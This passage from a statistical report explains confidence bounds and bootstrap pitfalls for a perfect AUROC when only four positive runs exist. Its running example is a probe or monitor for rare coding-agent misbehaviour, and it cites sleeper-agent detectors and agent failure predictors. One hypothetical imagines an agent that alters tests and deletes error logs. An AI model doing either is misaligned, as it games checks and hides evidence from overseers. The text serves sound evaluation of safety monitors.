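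$$P(\text{perfect separation})=\int_0^1 v^{mt}\,n(1-v)^{n-1}\,dv=\frac{\Gamma(mt+1)\,\Gamma(n+1)}{\Gamma(mt+n+1)}$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends factorials to fractions, with $\Gamma(k+1)=k!$ for whole numbers. With four positives, 19 negatives and a true AUROC of 0.80, $t$ is ¼ and $mt$ is 1. The formula reduces to 1!·19!/20!, or 1/20, so the lower bound is exactly 0.80. Under this assumption, extra negatives raise the bound slowly, to about 0.87 with 116 negatives, 0.91 with 1,000 and 0.93 with 10,000.

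The following table compares the three assumptions for samples with 116 negatives.

| Assumption | Chance of a perfect sample of 4 if the true AUROC is 0.80 | Lower bound from 4 positives | Positives needed for a bound of 0.80 / 0.90 / 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | up to 41% | 0.47 | 14 / 29 / 59 |
| Positives are either unmistakable or unnoticed | 13% | 0.73 | 6 / 14 / 29 |
| TPR = FPRᵗ | 0.9% | 0.87 | 3 / 6 / 12 |

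The lower bound can be even higher if the scores are assumed to be normally distributed. For the constructed example, numerical integration gives about 0.95 if positives and negatives have the same standard deviation, and about 0.85 if the positives' standard deviation is twice that of the negatives. The lower bound for the same four positives and 116 negatives therefore ranges from 0.47 to 0.95, depending on the researcher's assumptions. Obuchowski and Lieber (2002) simulated lower bounds for this situation in *Confidence Bounds When the Estimated ROC Area Is 1.0* and also found that they depended strongly on the shape of the ROC curve.

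The shape of the ROC curve matters so much because perfect separation depends on a small part of it. To outscore all 116 negatives, a positive usually needs a score that only about 1% of negatives reach. Two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ greatly in how many positives score that high. With a true AUROC of 0.80, the curve $\text{FPR}^t$ has a true-positive rate of 32% at a false-positive rate of 1%. If instead some positives score above every negative and the rest score like negatives, the rate is 60%.

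In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) simulated 10,000 samples of 20 positives and 20 negatives, with normally distributed scores and a true AUROC of 0.90. The measured AUROC was 1 in 14 samples, or 0.14%. For the same sample sizes and true AUROC, the rate would be about 0.27% if the ROC curve were $\text{FPR}^t$, and it could be as high as 12% without any assumption about the score distributions.

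Four positives are too few to determine which ROC curve shape applies, but published curves give some reason to doubt the simplest one. Fitting $\text{FPR}^t$ separately to the three published points for the sleeper-agent detector from MacDiarmid and colleagues gives $t$ values of 0.20, 0.024 and 0.011, so no single curve in the family comes close to all three points. Cortes and Mohri also object that intervals based on Hanley and McNeil's assumption are tight but possibly unsafe. For a new probe on a rare behaviour, the bound of 0.87 is therefore best treated as assuming well-behaved scores. The bound of 0.73 is more realistic where the behaviour may take forms that the probe misses entirely.

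### Other intervals and what they give at 1.0

Several general-purpose intervals avoid the zero standard error, but not all of them are informative. Kottas and colleagues wanted one that a reader could work out on a pocket calculator from the AUROC and the total number of cases, $N=m+n$. Their modified Wald interval is

$$\hat A\pm\left(z\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{0.75N-1}}+\frac{1}{2N}\right)$$

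where $\hat A$ is the measured AUROC and $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. The last term is a correction for small samples. At a measured AUROC of 1.0 it is the only term left, so the lower limit is $1-1/(2N)$, or 0.996 for the 120 runs.

The formula assumes groups of equal size. In simulations with equal groups, the corrected interval contained the true AUROC roughly as often as it should, and somewhat more often in the larger samples. With nine negatives for every positive, median coverage fell to 78%, or 76% without the correction. The constructed example is even more unbalanced, with 29 negatives for every positive. At a true AUROC of 0.90 and 120 runs, the square root in the formula is 0.032. Hanley and McNeil's formula, which accounts for the example having only four positives, gives 0.104, more than three times as much. Kottas and colleagues also tested Wilson's interval, a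 standard choice for proportions near 0 or 1. It gives a lower bound of 0.978 for a perfect AUROC from 120 runs, but it also depends only on the total number of runs.

Hanley and McNeil's formula works better when applied to possible true values of the AUROC instead of the measured one. The formula gives a standard error for each candidate value, and the candidate is rejected if 1.0 lies more than 1.645 standard errors above it. In the constructed example, the lowest candidate not rejected is about 0.77. This is well below the exact bound of 0.87 for the same family of curves, because the method treats the measured AUROC as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation with four positives.

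Newcombe's preferred interval is a variant of this idea, so it also remains informative at 1.0. *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (Newcombe, 2006), the first of his two papers on the subject, covers methods based on tail areas. Like the exact bounds above, these methods find the true value that would make the observed result just improbable enough. The second paper evaluates methods based on large-sample approximations.

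The R package auRoc uses Newcombe's recommended interval by default. Its documentation, *Various Methods to Estimate the AUC* (Feng, Manevski and Pohar Perme, 2020), describes many alternatives and cites a 2017 comparison of such intervals for small samples by Feng, Cortese and Baumgartner. Some of the alternatives fit normal or exponential distributions to the scores. These can give an AUROC below 1 even when the sample is perfectly separated, because they use the distances between scores as well as their order. With four positives, however, the result depends heavily on a spread estimated from four numbers. Taking logarithms of the scores can also change the result, although it leaves the ordinary AUROC unchanged.

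Another option is to report sensitivity, the share of positives the classifier catches at a fixed threshold, instead of AUROC. Sensitivity is a proportion, so the exact Clopper-Pearson interval applies. Catching four out of four positives gives a two-sided 95% interval of 40% to 100%. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 47%, the same as the assumption-free bound for AUROC, because both equal $0.05^{1/4}$. If none of the 116 negatives crosses the threshold, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 2.5%. Reporting the two rates separately shows that most of the uncertainty is in the sensitivity, which a single interval for AUROC can't show.

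A threshold that catches all four positives with no false alarms adds evidence only if the researcher set it before seeing the test scores. A sample AUROC of 1.0 already means that such a threshold exists.

A Bayesian analysis of the sensitivity starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value was before the test. Under a uniform prior, every sensitivity from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After the classifier catches four positives out of four, the probability that its sensitivity is below $s$ is $s^5$. The 5th percentile is therefore $0.05^{1/5}=0.55$, and the chance of catching the next positive is 5/6, or 83%. Jeffreys' prior, another common default that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, moves the 5th percentile to 0.64. With so few positives, changing the prior can matter more than adding another positive.

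| Method, applied to the constructed example | Lower bound | Informative at 1.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanley-McNeil or DeLong standard error | 1.00 | No |
| Modified Wald interval, corrected | 0.996 | No, ignores how few cases are positive |
| Wilson or exact binomial on all 120 runs | 0.98 | No, for the same reason |
| Hanley-McNeil formula at candidate values | 0.77 | Yes, but approximate |
| Separate pairs, no assumption about the curve | 0.47 | Yes |
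| Clopper-Pearson, for sensitivity | 0.47 | Yes |
| Uniform prior, for sensitivity | 0.55 | Yes, but depends on the prior |

### Selected classifiers and positives from one repository

The informative bounds apply to a single classifier that the researcher fixed before the test. If the researcher tried ten candidates and reported one that scored 1.0, each of the ten had a chance to reach that score by luck. Dividing the 5% by ten allows for this and lowers the assumption-free bound from 0.47 to $0.005^{1/4}=0.27$. The argument also fails under cross-validation because the pairs are no longer independent, so 0.47 is then only a rough guide.

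The bounds also assume that the four positives are independent draws from the population of interest. This is reasonable in the spread case, even if runs from the same repository resemble each other, because each positive comes from a different repository. The researcher can pair each positive with a negative from a different one of the eight repositories without positives. No two pairs then share a repository, so the bound of 0.47 holds for new repositories if the 12 in the sample are representative of them.

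When all four positives come from one repository, they may amount to a single independent draw. Suppose the classifier ranks every positive above all negatives in 5% of repositories and below all negatives in the rest. Its true AUROC is 0.05, far worse than guessing, but a researcher whose positives all come from one random repository will still measure a perfect AUROC one time in 20. The lower bound is therefore $0.05^{1/1}=0.05$, which rules out almost nothing, and it would be the same if that repository supplied forty positives.

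The result still gives a bound for further runs in that one repository. Its four positives and six negatives form four separate pairs, so the bound is 0.47 if the runs are independent of each other. For a claim about other projects, the exponent must use the number of repositories instead of the number of pairs. Positives from two repositories would raise the bound from 0.05 to 0.22. A bound of 0.80 without an assumption about the curve would require positives from at least 14 repositories, more than the constructed example contains.

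## What bootstrap resampling can and cannot fix

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the observed cases. Researchers often use it when they distrust a formula for the standard error. It needs no assumption about the shape of the ROC curve and works well for many statistics, but the standard version fails as completely as the formulas do for a perfect AUROC from four positives.

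### Why a perfect sample gives an interval of 1.0 to 1.0

The simplest version is the percentile bootstrap. In the constructed example, it works as follows:

1. Keep the classifier's score and the label for each of the 120 runs.
2. Draw four times from the four positives, putting each run back before the next draw. Some positives will appear more than once and others not at all. Draw 116 times from the negatives in the same way.
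3. Compute the AUROC of this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and sort the results.
5. Find the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. These are the limits of the 95% interval.

When every positive run in a sample scores above every negative run, the same is true in every bootstrap resample, because a resample contains only copies of the original runs. Each resample therefore has an AUROC of 1.0, and the interval runs from 1.0 to 1.0. A permutation test produces variation from the same data because it moves labels between runs, whereas the bootstrap keeps each score with its label.

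Drawing more resamples doesn't help, because four positives can produce only 35 different sets of four, and all of them give an AUROC of 1.0. More elaborate versions of the bootstrap also fail. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap shifts the percentiles by two quantities. The first depends on the share of resampled AUROCs below the measured one, which is zero here, so the correction is minus infinity. The second depends on how skewed the AUROCs are when the researcher leaves out one run at a time. Those AUROCs are also all 1.0, so the formula divides zero by zero. The studentised bootstrap divides by a standard error of zero.

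This failure is common when the classifier is good but imperfect. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.95 and each sample contains four positives and 116 negatives. If the ROC curve has the smooth form $\text{TPR}=\text{FPR}^t$, about 34% of samples will show perfect separation. Each of those samples gives an interval of 1.0 to 1.0, which misses the true value, so a nominal 95% interval can contain it at most 66% of the time. If each positive instead scores either above every negative or like a random negative, about 66% of samples show perfect separation, and the interval can contain the true value at most 34% of the time.

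### One misranked positive

The bootstrap does give an interval with some width once a positive ranks below some of the negatives, but the width can be misleading. Change the constructed example so that three positives still outscore every negative and the fourth ranks below a quarter of them, which is 29 of the 116. The AUROC falls to 435/464, or 0.9375. If the negatives stay fixed, the AUROC of a resample depends only on how many copies of the weak positive it contains:

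| Copies of the weak positive | Share of resamples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 0.9375 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 0.8750 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.8125 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.7500 |

The 95% interval is 0.81 to 1.0. Resampling the negatives as well blurs the five values but barely moves the limits.

A single run, the weak positive, determines the lower limit. If a share $r$ of the negatives outscores it, the limit is $1-\tfrac34 r$. The limit would be 0.63 if the run ranked in the middle of the negatives, 0.25 if it ranked below all of them, and 0.99 if it ranked just below the highest. The calculation doesn't account for how a fifth positive might have ranked. The limit of 0.81 is also far above 0.47, the lower bound that even four perfectly ranked positives would support without assumptions about the ROC curve.

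The bootstrap also understates the variation among the positives in the sample. The standard deviation of the resampled AUROCs in the table is 0.054, compared with 0.063 from the DeLong formula. Most of the gap arises because the formula divides the sum of the positives' squared deviations by three, one less than the number of positives, while the bootstrap in effect divides by four. With 100 positives, the choice of divisor would make almost no difference.

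Drawing more resamples reduces the error that comes from drawing them at random. In the table, 5.1% of resamples score 0.8125 or less, so the one-sided lower bound, which is the 5th percentile, is 0.8125. With a thousand resamples, that share will often fall below 5% by chance, and the bound will jump to 0.875. A very large number of resamples will reliably give 0.8125, but this only makes the calculation from the same four runs more precise.

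### How often small-sample intervals contain the true value

Simulations can test an interval method by measuring its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Obuchowski and Lieber ran such simulations for diagnostic tests in *Confidence Intervals for the Receiver Operating Characteristic Area in Studies with Small Samples* (1998). They found that large-sample intervals for the difference between two AUROCs had reasonably good coverage in small studies, but intervals for a single high AUROC could have poor coverage.

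The same problem occurs in tests of language models. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy and generated 200 tests of each size for every value. In small tests, bootstrap intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals did much better. Bootstrap intervals also too rarely contained the true value of F1, a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with sensitivity.

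In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found that when the true proportion of correct classifications was 0.95, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage with samples of 10 to 250 texts. The BCa version did better, but still had problems when the sample was small and the proportion high.

Neither Anglin nor Bowyer and colleagues tested AUROC, so their coverage figures don't apply to it directly. But the cause of those figures also affects AUROC, since a small sample from a good classifier often contains few errors or none, and resampling can't create any. For sensitivity, or for accuracy on independent questions, there is little reason to use the bootstrap, because better intervals are just as easy to compute.

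### Drawing runs, classes or repositories

The procedure above uses class-stratified resampling, which draws positives and negatives separately, so each resample has exactly four positives. This suits a study that fixed the number of positives in advance. If that number was left to chance, drawing from all 120 runs together makes more sense. The number of positives then varies, and 1.7% of resamples contain none and have no AUROC. In the near-perfect example, drawing this way lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.81 to about 0.77, mainly because the weak positive is the only positive in about 3% of resamples.

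Stratified resampling ensures that AUROC can be calculated for every resample, but it can't make up for having very few cases in one class. *Beyond Gate Weights* (Liang, Bhattacharjee and Campbell, 2026) studied a classifier that distinguishes clear cell kidney cancer from other types. The external test set had 39 clear cell cases and only two others. With stratified resampling, the full classifier had an AUROC of 0.782 and an interval of 0.641 to 0.897, while one component of its score had an AUROC of 0.462 and an interval of 0.000 to 0.974.

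Both intervals come from the same two cases. A quarter of resamples include only the first of the two, and another quarter include only the second, so the interval is wide if the two cases rank very differently. The component's figures are consistent with a score that ranked one of them wrongly against all 39 clear cell cases and the other correctly against 36. The full classifier's narrower interval suggests that it happened to rank the two cases similarly. Liang and colleagues caution that resampling two cases cannot represent the variety in the population.

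If runs from the same repository resemble each other, the researcher should resample whole repositories, which is called a cluster bootstrap. Each resample consists of 12 draws with replacement from the 12 repositories, and each draw includes all ten of that repository's runs. The next table compares the methods, assuming that the 29 negatives that score above the weak positive are scattered at random across repositories.

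| What the researcher draws | Resamples without a positive | 95% interval in the near-perfect example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, separately by class | 0% | 0.81 to 1.0 |
| Runs, both classes together | 1.7% | 0.77 to 1.0 |
| Repositories, spread case | 0.8% | 0.79 to 1.0 |
| Repositories, single-repository case | 35% | 0.92 to 0.96 |

The last row has the narrowest interval even though its evidence is the weakest. All four positives belong to one repository, so they enter a resample together or not at all. When they enter, exactly a quarter of the positives are weak, and only the negatives vary. Only the 35% of resamples without a positive would reveal the problem, because they show that another sample of 12 repositories might easily have contained no example of the behaviour.

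Software often discards resamples with no AUROC, and the values from the remaining 65% then look reassuringly consistent. If the classifier had separated the runs perfectly, all of these values would be 1.0. A researcher should at least report how many resamples had no AUROC. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) follows a similar practice in its simulations, reporting how often each method produced an interval and calculating coverage only from the attempts that did.

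A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the runs within each repository it draws. This restores some variation among the four positives, though they still come from one project. Anglin compared the cluster and hierarchical bootstraps on simulated data with about 30 texts per person. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. With a small correction added to both methods, coverage at 20 people was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical one. The constructed example has only 12 repositories, so even in the spread case a cluster bootstrap is likely to give too narrow an interval.

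### Books and paragraphs

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. It tested whether OpenAI's models recognised paywalled text from technical books by asking them to pick each original paragraph from a list that also contained three paraphrases. If a model had trained on the books published before its training cutoff, it should do better on them than on later ones. The AUROC measures how well the model's success rate separates the two groups. For GPT-4o, the comparison covered 24 books, only five of them published after the cutoff.

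The AUROC on paywalled text was 0.82 (bootstrap interval 0.60 to 0.96) when each book was scored by its average success rate, and 0.64 (0.63 to 0.66) when each paragraph was a separate case. The two AUROCs differ partly because averaging over a book removes much of the noise in single paragraphs. The paragraph-level interval is narrow because the bootstrap treated about 9,000 paragraphs as independent, even though they came from the same 24 books.

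The study also shows the effect of changing only the resampling unit. GPT-4o's paragraph-level AUROC was 0.63 over public and paywalled text together. Resampling paragraphs gave an interval of 0.62 to 0.65, and resampling whole books gave 0.50 to 0.75. The book-level interval, which is the relevant one for a claim about books in general, is about eight times as wide, and its lower end is barely above chance.

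Rosenblat and colleagues drew 2,000 resamples of books and reported that 1,992 were usable. The other eight contained books from only one side of the cutoff. Five of the 24 books came after the cutoff, so we would expect about seven such resamples, and discarding so few makes little difference. In the single-repository case, a researcher would have to discard about 700 of 2,000.

### Refitting the classifier

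The methods so far resample scores that a probe has already produced. This is right for measuring how well a particular probe works if it was trained on other data. Cross-validation, however, also trains the probe on the observed runs, so a different sample would have produced a different probe. Resampling fixed scores omits this variation. To include it, the researcher has to retrain the probe for each resample.

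Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report intervals of both kinds in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*. They collected 1,255 attempts by coding agents to write a test that detects a known bug, and asked a language model to rate how well each agent had worked. They then measured how much this rating improved predictions of whether the test would really detect the bug, over predictions based only on the agent's visible result and its cost. They resampled whole tasks to allow for similarities between attempts at the same task.

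| What the baseline already includes | Gain in AUROC | Fixed predictions | Refitted in every resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible result and cost | +0.050 | +0.020 to +0.081 | +0.013 to +0.095 |
| Simple counts of the agent's actions as well | +0.020 | +0.002 to +0.038 | −0.001 to +0.048 |

Refitting makes each interval about a third wider. In the second row, the interval now includes zero, which changes the conclusion. *Improving Variance and Confidence Interval Estimation in Small-Sample Propensity Score Analyses* (2025) found a similar pattern in studies that first model who receives a treatment and then estimate the treatment's effect. In small samples, intervals computed with the first model held fixed contained the true effect less often than intervals computed by refitting it.

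Even for their refitted intervals, Yan and colleagues treated tasks as the independent unit. Of the 208 successful tests in their data, 91% came from two of the seven repositories. If they had resampled repositories, 9% of draws would have included neither of those two. Their intervals therefore reflect uncertainty about new tasks in similar repositories better than uncertainty about new repositories.

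In the constructed example, refitting can make the AUROC vary even though the original value is 1.0. With class-stratified draws, only 9% of resamples contain all four positives. A probe trained on two or three of them may misrank the others, and if it often does, the perfect score was fragile. This result is useful only if the training and test sets share no runs.

### Duplicates, out-of-bag tests and optimism

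A resample contains many duplicates. If a researcher draws 120 runs with replacement and then splits them at random for five-fold cross-validation, about 55% of the test runs will have an identical copy in the training set. A probe that fits its training runs perfectly will score those copies correctly, even if the labels are random. The researcher can prevent this by keeping all copies of a run in the same fold.

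Another solution is to train on the resample and test on the runs it left out, called out-of-bag cases. On average, a resample leaves out about 37% of runs. With four positives and class-stratified draws, exactly one positive is out-of-bag in 56% of resamples, and none are in 9%. If all the positives come from one repository, drawing whole repositories makes an out-of-bag AUROC impossible, because either the test set or the training set will have no positives.

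An older approach keeps all cases for training and tries to subtract the resulting optimism. The apparent AUROC, $A_{\text{app}}$, comes from training and testing on the full sample. For each of $B$ resamples, the researcher trains a classifier on the resample and tests it twice, once on that resample and once on the original sample. The average difference estimates the optimism:

$$A_{\text{corrected}}=A_{\text{app}}-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(A_b^{\text{resample}}-A_b^{\text{original}}\right)$$

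Bootstrap optimism correction works badly for a classifier that memorises its training data, because most of the original runs are also in the resample. For example, a probe that has learned nothing general might give training positives the highest scores, training negatives the lowest, and unseen runs random scores in between. Its AUROC on the resample is 1. On the original sample, it can only misorder a pair if the resample left out both runs, which happens for about 12% of pairs. It gets half of those right by chance, so its AUROC is 0.94. The estimated optimism is therefore only 0.06, and the corrected AUROC is 0.94, even though the probe does no better than chance on new runs.

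The .632 bootstrap instead takes a weighted average, $0.368\,A_{\text{app}}+0.632\,A_{\text{oob}}$, where $A_{\text{oob}}$ is the average out-of-bag AUROC. The weights reflect the roughly 63.2% chance that a given case appears in a resample. For the useless probe this gives 0.68, which is still too high. Efron and Tibshirani's .632+ bootstrap, from 1997, gives the out-of-bag result more weight when overfitting is severe:

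$$w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368R},\qquad R=\frac{A_{\text{app}}-A_{\text{oob}}}{A_{\text{app}}-0.5}$$

The estimate is $(1-w)A_{\text{app}}+wA_{\text{oob}}$. For the useless probe $R$ and $w$ are both 1, so the result is the correct 0.5.

| Method | Useless probe that memorises | Probe with every out-of-bag AUROC at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent AUROC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimism correction | 0.94 | 1.00 |
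| .632 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| .632+ | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Out-of-bag | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These corrections estimate how much a classifier's performance drops on unseen cases, but they don't measure how uncertain that estimate is. If every out-of-bag test gives an AUROC of 1.0, every corrected AUROC is also 1.0.

*An Empirical Comparison of Model Validation Techniques for Defect Prediction Models* (Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) compared 12 ways to validate models that predict which software modules contain defects, using data from 18 systems. Out-of-bag testing gave the least biased estimates overall. The .632 bootstrap and optimism correction were heavily biased for random forests, which combine many decision trees and fit their training data closely, as a linear probe also can.

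This study's data were far less sparse than four positives, though researchers sometimes take it as support for bootstrapping sparse data. Its harder setting had three defective modules for every variable in the model. In one such sample, with 63 defective modules and 21 variables, the AUROC estimates still ranged from 0.58 to 0.73 depending on the method. Four positives and 4,096 activations give about 0.001 positives per variable. Newer tests don't cover data this sparse either. The simulations in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* go down to one positive per variable, but with at least eight variables, so their smallest samples have about eight positives.

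### Adding variation that the sample lacks

Some methods avoid the interval of 1.0 to 1.0 by adding data. The smoothed bootstrap adds random noise to each score it draws, as if each observed run represented a cluster of similar runs. The researcher chooses the amount of noise, and a common rule of thumb bases it on the spread of the scores. Suppose the four positives scored 90, 92, 94 and 96 out of 100 and no negative scored above 80. The rule gives noise with a standard deviation of about 2, so a positive would almost never fall to 80. Noise in the negatives might push a few of them above a positive, but each misordered pair lowers the AUROC by only 0.002.

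The lower limit therefore stays close to 1.0 unless the noise is very large. It also depends on the scale of the scores, so taking logarithms can change it. The added assumption is that unseen positives score much like the observed ones, and four positives are too few to establish that.

Anglin's correction adds invented cases instead of noise. For a proportion, the researcher adds one success and one failure to the sample before resampling. A classifier that catches four out of four positives then has five successes and one failure, which gives a sensible 95% interval for its sensitivity of 50% to 100%. In Anglin's simulations, the method's coverage for proportions was at least 95%.

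For AUROC, the researcher would also have to choose where the invented positive ranks, and this choice largely determines the interval. The interval is 0.40 to 1.0 if a fifth positive ranks below every negative, and 0.70 to 1.0 if it ranks in the middle of the negatives. Such an interval can still show how one missed positive would change the result, but its lower limit comes from the researcher's assumption.

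### Comparing two results, and errors that resampling repeats

The bootstrap is most useful when a sample contains enough positives, some of them misranked, or when comparing two scores on the same cases. The sleeper-agent test by MacDiarmid and colleagues has hundreds of positives and some ranking errors, so its AUROC would vary across resamples. The bootstrap can also account for dependence between runs without a new formula, if there are enough independent groups to resample.

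To compare two scores, the researcher evaluates both on each resample and records the difference. Much of the variation from which cases happened to be easy or hard then cancels out. Rosenblat and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4o on paywalled text and 0.64 on public text. The intervals overlapped, at 0.60 to 0.96 and 0.36 to 0.93, but the paired bootstrap gave a difference of 0.18 with an interval of 0.02 to 0.38. Yan and colleagues used the same method to compare ratings from a larger and a smaller model. The paired difference was 0.027, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.046, which established that the larger model's ratings were more useful. The separate results, which showed a clear gain from the larger model's ratings but not from the smaller model's, were not enough to establish this.

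Paired resampling can't show which of two classifiers is better if both separate the four positives perfectly from the negatives. The difference in their AUROCs is then zero in every resample, even if one classifier is much better than the other.

A reliable difference can also have an unintended cause. Most of the public text came from the openings of chapters, so Rosenblat and colleagues compared the last public passage with the first paywalled passage in the same chapter. The advantage for paywalled text disappeared (difference −0.06, interval −0.26 to 0.11). The original gap may have come from the text's style or position.

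Two of the five books treated as unseen turned out to have been partly available before the training cutoff. Leaving out one of them raised GPT-4o's AUROC on all text from 0.79 to 0.86. Resampling could not have corrected this labelling error, because a mislabelled book keeps its label in every draw. Similarly, if a probe relies on a repository's coding style, the resampled scores still reflect that shortcut.

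Bootstrap resampling also cannot account for forms of behaviour that never occurred in the sample. Suppose the coding agent sometimes alters tests and sometimes deletes error logs, but all four observed positives are altered tests. No resample will then contain a deleted log. Even if deleted logs made up 53% of all positives, about one in 20 samples of four positives would contain none.

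## Shortcuts and leakage that imitate a perfect classifier

A classifier can rank runs almost perfectly, even new runs from the same projects, without detecting the behaviour. It might instead respond to the coding style of one repository or to the length of a run. A researcher can look for such shortcuts by checking which pairs of runs the classifier orders correctly.

### Pairs within and between repositories

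Some positive-negative pairs consist of two runs from the same repository, and the rest combine runs from different repositories. If $w$ is the share of pairs from the same repository, AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

In the constructed example, $w$ is 36/464, or 7.8%, in the spread case and 24/464, or 5.2%, in the single-repository case, so comparisons between repositories determine almost the whole result. In the single-repository case, a score that only identifies the positive repository averages 0.974, because it ranks all 440 between-repository pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 24.

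The same shortcut is weaker in the spread case. Suppose the four repositories with a positive share a programming language, and a score based on language ranks their 40 runs above all others but orders those 40 at random. Each positive outscores all 80 negatives from the other eight repositories, but on average only half of the 36 negatives from these four. The AUROC averages 0.845 and reaches 1.0 once in 91,390 tries, compared with once in 210 in the single-repository case.

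If the measured AUROC is exactly 1.0, the within-repository AUROC is also 1.0, so recognising repositories could explain the whole result only with some luck. But a strong repository shortcut can make a perfect result much more likely for a mediocre detector. In the single-repository case, a probe that recognises the repository only has to rank the positives above six negatives instead of 116. If its ROC curve within the repository has the form $\text{TPR}=\text{FPR}^t$ and a true AUROC of 0.80, it will succeed one time in seven. A classifier that has the same curve against all negatives, without using the shortcut, would succeed one time in 117.

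### What failure predictors for coding agents learn

Researchers have measured this effect in failure predictors, which estimate during an agent's run whether it will fail. Here the positives are failed runs, and the task or issue corresponds to the repository. In an example from Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, and solved one task nine times and the other once. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but all attempts at a task get the same score, so the score can't predict which of them will fail.

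In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) looked for this problem in 3,492 runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each model attempted each issue once, and 994 runs failed. Their main predictors were logistic regressions on the words of the run so far, and they kept all runs on the same issue in the same fold. They compared these predictors with scores that don't depend on what the agent did. One was the issue's difficulty, measured by the share of 16 other models that failed it. Another was the model's failure rate on the training issues. The table gives AUROCs for the 2,840 runs that were still in progress after 20 steps.

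| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.924 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Model's failure rate | 0.567 | 0.724 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Words of the run so far | 0.630 | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.416 |

Difficulty alone reaches an AUROC of 0.924 because 99.66% of the 494,109 pairs compared runs on different issues. On the same issue, the predictor that used the words of a run reached 0.610, apparently because it had learned to recognise the weaker models. A predictor that detected trouble in the run itself should do better than chance whichever model failed, but this one fell below 0.5 when the stronger model failed. Adding it to a score that already combined difficulty and model changed the AUROC by −0.001 (90% interval −0.003 to 0.000). In all 18 versions that Shi and Assunção tested, the gain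 was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of 0.02 that they had set in advance.

Because each model attempted each issue only once, this study couldn't compare a failed and a successful run by the same model on the same issue. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made that comparison using repeated attempts. In 80,036 runs by three Llama models, predicting failure from the same model's failure rate in other attempts at the task gave an AUROC of 0.945 over all pairs of failed and successful runs. Predictors based on the first two turns of the run reached 0.644 over all pairs but only 0.517 within a task. In 67,074 runs by a stronger model, spread over 1,823 repositories, predictors reached 0.66 to 0.67 over all pairs but stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 within a task, even after twenty turns. Their above-chance AUROC on that dataset came entirely from differences between tasks.

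The study also tested linear probes on the activations of two open models that had attempted 500 tasks ten times each. After one to ten turns, the probes' average AUROC within a task was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. Yet the activations identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00 and predicted the length of the run so far almost exactly. For one of the models, a baseline with three measures of length beat the best probe's AUROC over all pairs by 0.03 to 0.09, but its AUROC within a task was only 0.50.

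The probes may still have detected a weak signal, because the data for that model were enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. Failures also became easier to predict later in a run, at least for the weaker agents. In the Llama runs, the within-task AUROC rose to 0.653 after twenty turns.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. A probe on the activations at the fourth token of a solution predicted, with an AUROC of 0.849, whether the answer would be correct. When Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem, on 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the probe was indistinguishable from chance.

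Predicting difficulty can help in choosing which tasks to attempt. With a limit of two million tokens, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues solved 162 tasks by prioritizing those likely to succeed with few tokens, compared with 53 by taking tasks in turn. But a monitor meant to stop a misbehaving agent has to tell apart runs that start from the same task.

### Run length and a perfect score from list order

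A simple control may not remove a shortcut completely. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the structure of a run, meaning which earlier results each step depends on, helps to detect failure once the run's length is known. On SWE-Gym, a set of 376 coding runs, adding structural features to a linear model of run length and event counts raised the AUROC by 0.147 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.214). When the researchers modelled run length with a spline, a flexible curve, adding the same features changed the AUROC by −0.005 (−0.026 to 0.015).

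Failed runs in SWE-Gym tend to be shorter, but the risk of failure may not change linearly with length. If it doesn't, a linear control removes only part of the effect of length, and any feature correlated with length can appear to add predictive value. Length matters little on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and the gain there was about the same with the linear and spline controls (0.046 and 0.045). Zhao and colleagues chose the spline after seeing the linear results and describe the comparison as exploratory.

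CatchBench also contains a perfect score that came from how the data were assembled. One of its tasks is to flag tools that an agent has access to but doesn't need. In one of the six data sources, the needed tool always came first in the list. A rule that ignored what the tools did, kept the first one and flagged the rest found all 510 unneeded tools with no false alarms. The rule was not perfect on the other five sources.

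### Leakage through scaling, selection and duplicates

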